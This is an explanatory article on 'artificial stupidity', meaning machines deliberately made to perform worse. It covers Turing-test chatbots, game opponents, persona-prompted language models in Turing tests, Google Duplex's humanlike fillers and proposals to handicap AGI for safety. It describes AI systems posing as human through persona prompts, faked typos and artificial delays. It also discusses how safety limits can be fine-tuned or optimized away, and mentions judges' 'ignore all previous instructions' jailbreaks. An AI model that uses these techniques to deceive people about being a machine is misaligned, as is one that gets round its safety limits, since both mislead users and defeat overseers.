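# Artificial stupidity: making machines perform worse on purpose, from faked human errors to safety limits on AI

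## What artificial stupidity is and what it is used for

Artificial stupidity is the practice of deliberately making a machine perform a task worse than it could, usually at or near human level. Programmers have used it to help chatbots pass for people and to give players of computer games an opponent they can beat, and in 2018 two researchers proposed it as a way to make advanced artificial intelligence safer. The idea is older than the name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed the objection that a few arithmetic problems would expose a computer posing as a person, because of its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed to pass for a person would deliberately make mistakes calculated to confuse the questioner.

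Turing had in mind a contest he called the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. In its first form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which, while the man tries to cause a wrong answer. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the interrogator has to tell a person from a computer. The interrogator sees only the typed replies but may ask about almost anything.

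One of Turing's specimen questions is to add 34957 to 70764. The answer, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing printed the wrong figure without comment, but it is exactly what a person gets by forgetting to carry the one from the tens column to the hundreds. A reply of 12, or a wrong reply within a millisecond, would have given a machine away as surely as the right answer. To make mistakes the way people do, a program needs some model of human error as well as the ability to add. Turing remarked that a mechanical fault would probably show itself in an unsuitable choice of mistake. He also observed that a man pretending to be the machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

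Turing separated "errors of functioning", in which an electrical or mechanical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine that is working properly outputs a false statement. The faked sum is a planned error of conclusion, not a malfunction. Errors of conclusion can also be unplanned. Turing's example was a machine that generalises from past cases, which will sometimes be wrong however well it works. Mistakes of that sort are not artificial stupidity in the sense that matters here.

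Turing made the same point again in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, saying that the computer would be "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes the remark in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

### The history of the term

The Economist applied the phrase "artificial stupidity" to faked human error in an editorial of that title about the first Loebner Prize, a public contest modelled on the Turing test and held in November 1991. Turing had not used the phrase for this. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the contest, where Shieber was a referee. The writer of the editorial complained that a program had done well partly by imitating human typing errors, and that this was a poor use of a computer. People are already plentiful, the writer argued, and the point of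 a machine should be to perform differently from them, preferably better.

The editorial appeared in the issue of August 1, 1992, though some later accounts give 1993. *On Artificial Intelligence* (1982), a short note on a personal website, has an addendum dated July 31, 1992 that quotes the editorial at length and cites the August 1 issue. The dates are consistent because The Economist goes on sale a day before its cover date. The note itself, which its author dates to October 1982, already used the phrase, but to mock robot builders for really trying to make stupid and docile humans. The Economist therefore probably did not coin the phrase, but it gave the term its lasting meaning.

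Game programmers were using the phrase by the early 2000s. In *Trigger Happy*, a book about video games, Steven Poole wrote that the opponents in new games, which were often advertised at the time as having revolutionary AI, were actually "dressed up in a kind of artificial stupidity". A chip calculates so much faster than a person that it ought to win any contest of quick and accurate reactions, so the programmer's job is to reduce its skill until it shows typically human failings. In 2004 the game developer Lars Lidén used the phrase as the title of a chapter of practical rules for doing this well.

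In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) extended the idea from entertainment to safety. They suggested holding artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, to human limits so that people would not lose control of it. They call an AI artificially stupid on a task when it has been deliberately limited to match a human's ability to do that task, and they treat Turing's arithmetic, the chatbots and the game opponents as earlier cases. Their definition is a little narrower than ordinary usage, which also covers game opponents tuned for beginners that may play well below most people, but in both senses the machine is deliberately made to perform worse than it could.

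Other writers use "artificial stupidity" for poor performance that nobody intended. In *What is Game AI?*, the game developer Kevin Dill (2013) uses it for a character doing something that looks obviously wrong, such as walking into a wall or ignoring a player who is shooting at it. He says this is the one thing a designer must avoid at all costs. Yet one of the remedies he lists is to make characters stupid on purpose. Some studios fill a game with zombies and make them a bit dim, so that players will put any accidental strangeness down to the character. The literary scholar Michael Falk, in *Artificial Stupidity*, applies the term to image-recognition systems that misapply the categories they have learned, for instance by detecting a face in the picture on somebody's T-shirt. Salon's 2003 article *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* is about a prize-winning chatbot that had next to no intelligence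 and picked its replies from a very long list of canned answers. From the outside, a machine that can do no better may look just like one that somebody has handicapped.

### Three purposes, three standards of success

A chatbot that makes typing errors, a game opponent that aims badly and an AGI with restricted memory are all made to perform worse on purpose, but for different reasons, so a handicap that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

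A machine meant to pass for human succeeds if it fools the judge, however well it could perform without its mistakes. Turing's standard was how often the interrogator decides wrongly. He forecast that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Fooling three people in ten would meet that forecast.

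Players of a computer game usually know that their opponent is a program, so the designer of a fair match doesn't need to hide it. Dill judges the program by whether it gives players the experience the developers intended, such as excitement, suspense or a sense of power. An opponent that always wins will generally fail this test, and so will one that loses too obviously, because, as Dill says of games that secretly arrange the player's victory, nobody likes being patronised. The designer has to set the right level of difficulty and also make the weak play look sensible, and the second may be harder.

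When artificial stupidity is used for safety, the maker wants a system that cannot do certain things, or at least will not do them under any conditions it is likely to meet, including deliberate attempts to defeat the limit. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's stated goal is a system whose capabilities do not exceed people's by several orders of magnitude. The system does not have to pass as human. Human level is only a ceiling, and they would accept a machine less capable than the average person if it was still generally intelligent. Average behaviour is a poor guide to whether a safety limit works, because a limit that gives way once, to the one person determined to remove it, may have failed altogether. A chatbot, by contrast, can be caught out seven times in ten and still do what Turing hoped for.

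### Output limits and capability limits

Handicaps also differ in where they act. An output limit changes what a system shows but leaves its ability intact, whereas a capability limit changes the ability itself. For example, suppose a user asks two pocket calculators, one with each kind of limit, for 47 × 86, which is 4042.

The first calculator has an ordinary multiplying circuit and one extra instruction, which changes a digit before the answer is displayed. It works out 4042 and shows 4142. This is an output limit, and anyone who can open the case can remove it by deleting the instruction. Often the user can recover the correct answer without opening the case. If the instruction always adds 100, the user can subtract 100. If it alters the answer at random, the user can repeat the calculation several times and look for the answer that recurs.

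Turing described a random limit of this type himself, in explaining how a digital computer could pass for a differential analyser, a less exact kind of calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. Asked for the value of π, the computer would choose between five answers with fixed probabilities:

| Answer given | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

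Scattering the answers is a good imitation of a real analyser, whose answers would also vary. But it doesn't keep π from the user, because anyone who asks a hundred times will see 3.14 about 55 times. A designer can prevent this by always giving the same wrong answer to the same question, but the user can then work out the right answer from a related question. With the first calculator, for example, the user can ask for 470 × 86 and move the decimal point.

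The second calculator has a circuit for adding but none for multiplying, so nothing happens when the user presses the multiplication key. This is a capability limit, because there is no correct answer inside the machine to uncover. The user can still multiply by repeated addition. To multiply 47 by 86, they can add up six 47s and eight 470s, which gives 282 plus 3760, or 4042, after about fourteen additions. If the calculator is programmable, a short program can do those additions automatically. Turing called digital computers universal machines because, speed apart, any one of them with enough storage and a suitable program can do the work of any other. To make the limit effective, the designer would also have to restrict the number of steps or the memory, and even then the user could split the sum into short pieces and keep the running total on paper. The strength of a capability limit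 therefore depends on how hard it is to rebuild the missing ability from what remains, with whatever outside help is available.

Which calculator is better depends on its purpose. In the imitation game the first is better, because it could produce a believable slip every time, while the second would be hopeless, since a person asked for 47 × 86 at least tries to answer. Slashdot's *Believable Stupidity In Game AI* quotes Mick West, a co-founder of the game studio Neversoft, on the same problem in games. He says the simplest way to weaken a program is to let it calculate less, but that it then makes mistakes so stupid that no human would ever make them. For safety the second calculator is better, because the first still contains everything its designer was worried about, and a tester who judges it by its display will underrate it.

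Some systems do not fall clearly on one side. A chess program limited to a tenth of a second per move plays worse because it examines fewer positions. This is a capability limit while the setting lasts, but anyone with access to the settings can quickly undo it. Anyone judging a limit therefore has to find out both what the system can do now and how much work it would take to restore its full ability.

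### Compute, weights, fine-tuning and optimization pressure

A calculator has an identifiable part that multiplies, but most current AI systems do not. Understanding what someone can limit instead requires a few basic terms.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures the total amount of calculation, while FLOP per second measures its rate. A machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day, and a machine half as fast reaches the same total in two days. A cap on the rate therefore does not limit the total.

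A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them a little at a time, over a great many examples, until the model's outputs improve. The trained model consists of these weights and a comparatively short program for using them. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and train it further, even if the original developer objects. The information a model uses for multiplication or chemistry is generally spread over many weights and mixed with information about other things, so removing a single ability is much harder than leaving out a circuit.

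Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It normally takes far less compute than the original training because most of the learning has already happened. A developer can use it to impose a handicap, for example by training a model on examples in which it declines questions about some subject. Someone else who has the model's weights can fine-tune it on examples in which it answers those questions.

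That leaves optimization pressure, meaning any process that keeps selecting for better performance. A factory might make copies of the first calculator with small random changes, test each one on arithmetic, and base the next batch on those that score best. Before long, one copy would have a broken digit-altering instruction. It would outscore the others, and every calculator made from then on would be accurate, though nobody had decided to remove the limit. The second calculator's limit would last longer, because it would take several changes together to let a machine multiply by adding, but selection would still favor a copy that could multiply.

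Training an AI model is a process of this kind, and so is commercial competition, in which customers move to whichever product does more. A system with its own goals could put the same pressure on itself. In 1950, Turing expected that machines would soon observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their own programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that limits on an AGI's hardware would not be enough if it could upgrade that hardware or buy computing power online, and they assume that limits in its software will stop it from doing so.

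Whether optimization removes a deliberate handicap depends on what the process rewards. In the imitation game, a well-placed mistake helps a machine pass as human, so a programmer who keeps selecting the most successful version will keep and refine the mistakes. A game studio that wants satisfied customers has a similar reason to keep its computer opponents beatable. Safety limits are seldom rewarded in this way, because the ability they restrict is usually one that somebody would pay for or that would help the system do what its training rewards.

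## Making a program pass for a person in conversation

To pass for a person in typed conversation, a program must limit its output to what a plausible person might type. The designer has to decide who that person is, how much they will admit to knowing, how they write and how quickly they answer. For most of the history of chatbots, designers used these choices to hide weakness. The programs could barely hold a conversation, so designers imitated the kind of person who would converse just as poorly. Large language models generate fluent text on almost any subject, so designers now use much the same techniques to hide knowledge and polish that would reveal the machine.

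### A character with an excuse

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote the chatbot ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. It often turned the user's statements into questions. In its best-known version, ELIZA played a psychotherapist who follows Carl Rogers. Such therapists do something similar on purpose, though it would be maddening from most people. Hutchens (1996), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, called the choice of role smart. He had just entered two chatbots of his own in a contest and described them as nothing more than "glorious hacks".

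The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby took the idea further with PARRY, a simulated paranoid patient. In an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 1972, psychiatrists read transcripts of typed interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at picking out the program. The usual explanation, which Shieber gives, is that paranoid patients are often unresponsive and change the subject without warning, as a program does when it has failed to process a question. Weizenbaum responded with a parody, a model of infantile autism that responded exactly as the patient does, "not at all", and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached. The parody is a little unfair to PARRY, which kept track of the conversation, became more hostile when provoked and, in a transcript that Hutchens reprints, steered the talk towards a bookmaker who had failed to pay up. But Weizenbaum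 was right that judges' mistakes are weaker evidence of a program's ability when the character's condition excuses more of its failures.

Colby was also one of the six entrants in the first Loebner Prize contest, at the Computer Museum in Boston on November 8, 1991. Shieber refereed from the room where the human participants sat. The organisers knew that no program of the day could pass as human under Turing's open-ended questioning, so they limited each participant, human or machine, to a single topic and barred the judges from using "trickery or guile". They recruited the ten judges from the public through a newspaper advertisement. Four people were meant to take part at hidden keyboards, but rented equipment failed and only two did. Each judge spent about seven minutes with each of the eight participants, then ranked them from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the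 machines ended and the people began.

On average the judges ranked both humans above every program, but when they drew lines between people and programs, they mistook a program for a person in eight of sixty verdicts (ten judges on six programs). Five of those errors concerned the winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist III, so half the judges took it for a person even though it made little sense. When one judge mentioned the dreary weather and asked for a joke, the program replied with a saying about the weather, repeated another of the judge's sentences with the pronouns switched, and finished with a long typed groan.

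Shieber attributed the program's success to Weintraub's choice of topic, "whimsical conversation", which is a manner of talking more than a subject. A program that answers a question about burgundy with a non sequitur has plainly failed, but non sequiturs are expected in whimsical conversation, and when a reply happened to fit, the judge could take it for wit. Shieber called the manoeuvre "parry's finesse", after Colby's program, and thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole. Robert Epstein, who ran the contest, gave a similar explanation to Discover (1992). He said people are tolerant of poets, wise men and the mentally ill, and "We'll accept them as human even if what they say is nonsense."

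The other three mistakes fit this fairly well. Two concerned Colby's entry, which talked about unhappy relationships, and one concerned a program that simulated a seven-year-old. The programs that discussed burgundy, dry martinis and small talk fooled nobody. But the rules may account for some of the errors. The judges knew that at least two participants were human, so once only two humans remained, a judge who classed one of them as a machine had to class a machine as human to reach two. Epstein replied that this could have forced only two of the mistakes, and that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for human had ranked it above at least one of the real people.

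Later designers gave their programs biographies that excused their ignorance. For the 1995 contest, the first without set topics, the programmer Thomas Whalen invented a cleaner who could barely read, and so knew nothing from books or newspapers, and who worked nights, and so missed prime-time television. He also gave the cleaner a story about trouble with the boss, hoping judges would ask about it and land on questions with prepared answers. In one transcript the cleaner complains of a bad stomach, the judge asks about "taking" a stomach medicine, and the program, evidently matching the wrong sense of the word, answers that it never stole anything in its life. The reply is almost plausible from somebody who feels accused of theft. Away from the story, the program fell back on "Huh?" and "Beats me". It came second to Weintraub's program, and Whalen attributed the loss to his refusal to use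 non sequiturs.

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that three programmers developed in Saint Petersburg in 2001, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. This persona excused gaps in its general knowledge and mistakes in its English. It convinced 29% of the judges that it was human at a contest in 2012 and 33% at another on June 7, 2014. The second result was just over the 30% in Turing's forecast, and the organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that the chatbot had passed the Turing test. But a judge who thinks they may be talking to a child writing in a foreign language will forgive many faults that would expose a program posing as an educated adult.

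### What the character admits to knowing

One of the two humans in the 1991 contest, Cynthia Clay, chose to talk about Shakespeare. Three judges classed her as a machine, at least one of them reasoning that no "human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Showing more knowledge than a judge expects of a person counts against any contestant, human or machine, and a language model has that much knowledge on nearly every subject.

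The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used a persona prompt to help models pass for human. A persona prompt is a set of written instructions telling a model what kind of person to imitate. Theirs specified a personality, limits on the character's knowledge, and rules of style. The character was an introverted 19-year-old who followed internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they also wrote a minimal prompt whose main instruction was "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." The journal version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), analyses the reasons judges gave for their verdicts. Reasons that cited ignorance were among the most accurate. "They didn't know something that any AI should know," one judge wrote. Ignorance was therefore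 still a fairly good sign of a real person, which suggests that the models, taken together, had not hidden enough of what they knew.

A persona prompt doesn't remove the model's knowledge, so a judge may be able to get past it. Some judges tried "jailbreaks", such as telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. Others typed nonsense or hit keys at random. These judges were the most likely to identify the human correctly, but there were few of them, and Jones and Bergen caution that people who thought of these tactics may just have been better judges. The 1991 rules had forbidden such tactics. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later in the conversation, and Shieber pointed out that this would count as trickery.

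### Style and spelling

The best-known explanation of Weintraub's success is the imitated typing errors that annoyed The Economist, not whimsy. Shieber printed the transcripts uncorrected, and in one of them the program's reply includes "Would you pre]fer it if it was not true", with a stray bracket that looks like a slip of the finger. But the sentence then repeats the judge's own complaint with muddled pronouns and a misplaced "aren't you" at the end. The typing error may make a judge think of someone at a keyboard, but whimsy explains why a person would write such a sentence and the error does not.

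The two explanations are compatible, and Shieber lists random typing errors among the tricks that the contest rewarded. But his own explanation has better support. It helps explain why some programs fooled people and others did not, and both Epstein, who organised the contest, and Whalen, who competed against Weintraub in later years, pointed to the nonsense. No judge saw the same program with its spelling corrected, so the effect of the errors can't be measured from the contest. Weintraub's second win, in December 1992, is evidence against the topic explaining everything, because his topic that time, "men vs. women", gave him no official licence to be whimsical. However, he faced only two rival programs, and according to Shieber he used the same strategy.

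More recent evidence suggests that clean spelling can give a machine away. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language-model agents into online chat rooms, four to a room, for three minutes at a time, then asked every participant which of the others were human. An automatic checker, adjusted to allow common slang, found about twice as many spelling errors in the people's messages as in the models'. Of the four models used, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct made the most errors, nearly as many as the people did, and human judges were least accurate with it, at 64%. They were most accurate, at 74%, with gpt-oss-20b, which made the fewest errors.

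That fits the idea that judges took misspellings as a sign of humanity, but four models are very few, and they differ in much besides spelling. There were also only 17 people, 13 of whom worked or studied in computing. Length was a more conspicuous difference between people and models. People averaged 5.3 words a message, and the models wrote more than three times as much, in about three and a half times as many messages. Yet the judges did about equally well against talkative and terse models, so Di Maio and colleagues doubt that length alone gave the machines away. Designers need to make errors suit the rest of the message, because a typo looks more natural in five hurried words than in the middle of a well-organised paragraph.

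### Reply timing

A language model can usually produce a short reply faster than anyone could type it, so the designer has to add a delay. Jones and Bergen calculated theirs, in seconds, as follows:

delay = 1 + *a* × (characters in the reply) + *b* × (characters in the previous message) + *c*

The program draws *a*, *b* and *c* afresh for each message so that the timing is not suspiciously regular. The value of *a* varies around 0.3 and represents typing time. At five characters to a word, 0.3 seconds per character is about 40 words a minute, an ordinary typing speed. The value of *b* varies around 0.03 and represents reading time, at a fast 400 words a minute. The last term is a random pause from a gamma distribution, which gives mostly short waits and occasionally a longer one. Its parameters are 2.5 and 0.25, and if the 0.25 is a scale, the average pause is about 0.6 seconds.

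Suppose the judge sends a message of 40 characters and the model replies with 30. Typing takes 30 × 0.3 = 9 seconds and reading takes 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 seconds. With the fixed second and the average pause, the total delay is 11.8 seconds.

The rule makes long replies slow. At the game's limit of 300 characters, typing alone would take 90 seconds of a five-minute conversation, so the delay only works well for a character who writes briefly. The formula also leaves out thinking time. If a judge typed "Add 34957 to 70764", a six-digit answer would arrive after about four seconds, whereas Turing had allowed thirty. A designer who expected many such questions would want a delay that grew with how hard the task is for a person, which is much harder to calculate than the number of characters.

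### The experiments of Jones and Bergen

In the three-party test, each judge chatted with two witnesses at once on a split screen, knowing that one was a person and the other a machine. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge saw only about four replies from each witness.

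The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. A machine that judges could not tell from a person would win half the time.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
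| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three out of four games. With the minimal prompt, it won about one in three. Both minimally prompted models did clearly worse than chance among the undergraduates, but among the Prolific participants their shortfall was too small to rule out luck. ELIZA served as a check on whether the judges were guessing at random. If they had been, it would have won about half its games, but it won fewer than a quarter. Some judges chose ELIZA because they thought it was too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. Rudeness has also helped people seem human. The person whom the Loebner judges rated most human in 1994 credited his success to being moody, irritable and obnoxious,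 according to The Atlantic (2011).

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a further study with fifteen-minute games. It had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired by then. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA dropped to 17%. The extra time helped judges identify ELIZA, the old rule-based program, but not the language models. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant. This study had no minimal-prompt condition, so the only evidence on the prompt's effect comes from the five-minute games.

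That evidence shows that the persona prompt as a whole made a large difference, but not which part was responsible, because personality, admitted knowledge and style all changed together. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, reports Bergen as explaining that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would. He may be right, but the experiment did not isolate mistakes. Slang, brevity or a bored tone could have produced the same result. An experimenter could easily test this directly by correcting the spelling in the persona-prompted model's replies for half the judges and leaving everything else alone. The effect of the delay is just as hard to assess, since Jones and Bergen applied it to every machine, including ELIZA.

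The 73% also reflects careful selection, because Jones and Bergen used the prompt and models that had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the models if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) also criticize the test itself in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*. They object that participants switched between judging and being judged, that nobody checked whether they understood the instructions, and that they got no reward for a correct verdict. They take the judges' failure to spot ELIZA in about a quarter of games as a sign that the test was flawed. Their own experiment used a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with a prompt that asked for occasional typos, self-corrections and hesitation. Of the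 41 people who chatted with it for two minutes in a single window, 18 (44%) identified it as an AI. Of another 31 people, who had five minutes, a human to compare it with and a cash bonus for a correct answer, 22 (71%) did.

These results show that the setting matters, though the samples are small and Rahimov and colleagues also changed several things at once. They don't overturn the findings of Jones and Bergen, who also gave their judges a human for comparison and used far larger models. Bonuses and trained judges might well lower the 73%. In both of Rahimov and colleagues' settings, the prompt made the model harder to detect; without it, the proportions were 68% and 93%.

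Rahimov and colleagues make a more basic objection to an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, in which judges also did worse than chance. They argue that judges can't tell a perfect imitation from the original, so a machine should never win more than half the time, and a higher score means that the experiment was faulty. A win rate of 73% does mean that the judges could tell GPT-4.5 from a person but misread the difference. Anyone who had learned to distrust the more convincing witness would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and that real people match this idea to varying degrees, so one human witness would often beat another as well. If so, the high score doesn't show that the experiment was faulty, but it is likely to be temporary, because judges who learn how machines imitate people will change their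 idea of how a machine behaves.

### Whether such tests reward the wrong thing

The Economist had called faked human failings a poor use of a computer, but Shieber made a more technical case against the Loebner Prize. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day, awarded every year for the highest flight. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so the next entrants build bigger springs, and after 25 years the organisers announce that the science of flight has made little progress. Shieber thought the Loebner contest worked the same way. The real problem was so far out of reach that entrants could gain on their rivals only through tricks such as evasive answers and random typing errors. He also thought the publicity did harm. *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992), a report by the contest's host, The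 Computer Museum, opened with the claim that computers had made history.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, offered a modest defence of the contest. He said it would reveal little about AI for a long time but something about human foibles. Shieber answered that it was not a controlled experiment and that researchers had already studied how people behave when they communicate through computers. His criticism is hard to dispute for the 1991 contest, since two humans were missing and a rule barred awkward questions, which would spoil any study of human judgement.

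Jones and Bergen's experiments are a better basis for Dennett's defence, because they had random assignment, a human in every comparison and ELIZA as a check. Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks alone could not get a machine to 50%, since it would have to seem more human than half of the people it meets. This argument is a bit too quick, because if judges go largely by style, a machine might beat people on style alone, and style was the most common kind of reason judges gave, in 27% of cases. ELIZA's record is stronger evidence that tricks are not enough. ELIZA relies on little else, and it won 23% of its five-minute games and 17% of its fifteen-minute games. The persona prompt worked because the model behind it could keep up a conversation.

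These results count against the test as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 scored 36% with one prompt and 73% with the other, though its abilities were the same. GPT-4o scored slightly lower than ELIZA, though it is far more capable by any ordinary standard. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had in mind. Jones and Bergen largely accept this criticism and suggest treating the test as a measure of humanlikeness.

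That measure is useful because it shows how easily a machine could stand in for a person without the other party noticing, which people who run frauds or spread propaganda have reason to want. This is the best reply to Shieber and The Economist. The Economist mainly addressed whether anyone should build such a machine, which is a separate question from whether somebody should find out how well it works. The second question hardly seemed urgent in 1992, when PC Therapist could fool half of a lay panel but people who knew ELIZA's methods easily saw through it. In the 2026 study, neither familiarity with chatbots nor knowledge of how language models work reliably helped anyone pick out the human.

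## Adding human flaws to products, and telling users

Unlike judges in a Turing test, who know that they may be talking to a machine, someone answering the phone at a hair salon usually has no reason to suspect it. On May 8, 2018, Google presented Duplex, a program that makes bookings by telephone, and played recordings of its calls at the company's developer conference. Quartz's *Google is trying to get computers to talk as awkwardly as humans* describes one call to a salon, in which the synthetic voice begins with "Umm", asks for a time between 10am and, "uh", 12pm, and fills a silence with "Mm-hmm". The conference audience cheered. According to Scientific American, the receptionist had no idea that the caller was a program.

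### Why Google added the "um"

Duplex turns the other person's speech into text, chooses a reply with a neural network trained on anonymised phone conversations, and reads it aloud with a speech synthesiser, as the engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex*. The program inserts fillers such as "um" where the synthesiser joins two very different pieces of sound, and where it adds an artificial wait. A filler there signals that the program is still processing, much as people say "um" while they gather their thoughts. Leviathan and Matias reported that conversations with fillers sounded more familiar and natural in user studies, but they gave no figures.

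Google also adjusted the timing of Duplex's replies. People expect an immediate answer to "hello?", so Duplex switched to faster, less reliable models and replied in under a tenth of a second, usually more hesitantly, like a person who hasn't quite understood. Google found that it sometimes helped to delay the reply to a really complex sentence.

Some of these hesitations are more artificial than others. A tentative answer from a less reliable model reflects real uncertainty, and an "um" during real processing shows that the system is still working, as a progress bar does. The extra delay after a complex sentence is artificial stupidity in the strict sense, because Duplex could have answered sooner. Google's reason was that a badly timed reply makes a conversation awkward even when the words are right. Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot Mildred for a similar reason, after customers complained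 that it answered unnaturally fast.

Many people who heard the recordings objected. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" because the program pretended to be human and added the fillers to deceive the person on the line. Two days after the event, Google promised a product "with disclosure built-in" and described the recordings as an early technology demo (Fortune, 2018). Google did not tell BuzzFeed News how the disclosure would work (*Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*). In demonstrations that June, Duplex introduced itself as Google's automated booking service but kept the fillers.

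### Experiments on artificial delays

Researchers have tested whether slowing a chatbot's replies improves it, and they disagree. In *Faster is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) compared near-instant replies with replies whose delay increased with the complexity of the reply and of the message before it. In their online customer-service experiment, users found the delayed chatbot more human and were more satisfied with it.

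A field experiment with real money was less encouraging. For *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020) built a chatbot that let customers of an American clothing retailer sell back used clothes. They randomly varied the cash offer and whether the chatbot used humour, delayed its replies or had a more sociable manner. The appendix that Schanke (2020) published with *Effects of 'Humanizing' Chatbots* covers 323 cases. With at least one of these features, the rate of completed sales was roughly 6 to 12 percentage points above a base of about 2%. But humour accounted for most of the gain, at 6.7 points. Delay had an estimated effect of -1.2 points, with a standard error of 3, so its true effect could easily be zero.

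Delay also made customers respond more strongly to the size of the offer. Schanke and colleagues suggest that people judge whether a humanlike buyer's offer is fair, as they would in a negotiation, so a retailer that makes low offers might do worse if its chatbot seems human. In a separate test with 426 paid online workers, delay made the chatbot less likeable, but this is weak evidence about customers because a slower chatbot lowered the workers' hourly pay.

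Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, tested whether users' prior experience with chatbots could explain such conflicts. They told 202 students that they would be using a chatbot, then had them ask it about mobile phone plans. It replied either at once or after 2.3 seconds on average. The students then rated its "social presence", meaning the sense of warmth and human contact, from 1 to 7. Among those who had never used a chatbot, the delay raised the average rating from 3.12 to 3.80. Among those who had, it lowered the average from 4.25 to 3.74. The novices presumably expected a chatbot to reply at a person's pace, and the others at a machine's. However, the students' stated intention to use the chatbot barely differed with the delay (4.47) and without it (4.44), so a company might gain very little either way.

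Newer work with a language model suggests that delays can still improve ratings among people who regularly use AI, and that experience is therefore not the whole explanation. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people who used AI assistants at least monthly writing and advice tasks to do with GPT-4o. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness at 2 seconds, 6.09 at 9 and 6.11 at 20. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9. The effects were small (the delay explained about 4% of the variation in thoughtfulness), and trust did not change.

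The two results can both be right, because the shortest delay in this experiment was about as long as the "slow" condition in the students' experiment, and thoughtfulness is not the same as warmth. Users may also have learned since 2022 that some models take longer in order to reason more carefully. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, though the server was actually holding GPT-4o's reply in memory until the time was up.

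### Experiments on typing errors

Some early chatbot designers thought that typing errors would make a program seem human. In *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment by Westerman and colleagues in which such errors made a chatbot seem less human. Bührke and colleagues suspected that random errors might be the problem, so they took theirs from a classification of the slips that human typists make, such as hitting a neighbouring key or leaving out a letter. They had 228 people book an electric bicycle through one of four chatbots, with or without errors and with or without a humanlike design. The humanlike version was called Laura, used emoticons and openly said that it was not human.

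The errors again made the chatbot seem less human. The drop was about half a standard deviation for Laura and too small to rule out chance for the plain chatbot. Participants blamed the developer. Some wrote that typing errors were unprofessional, or that the chatbot should not be released until someone corrected them.

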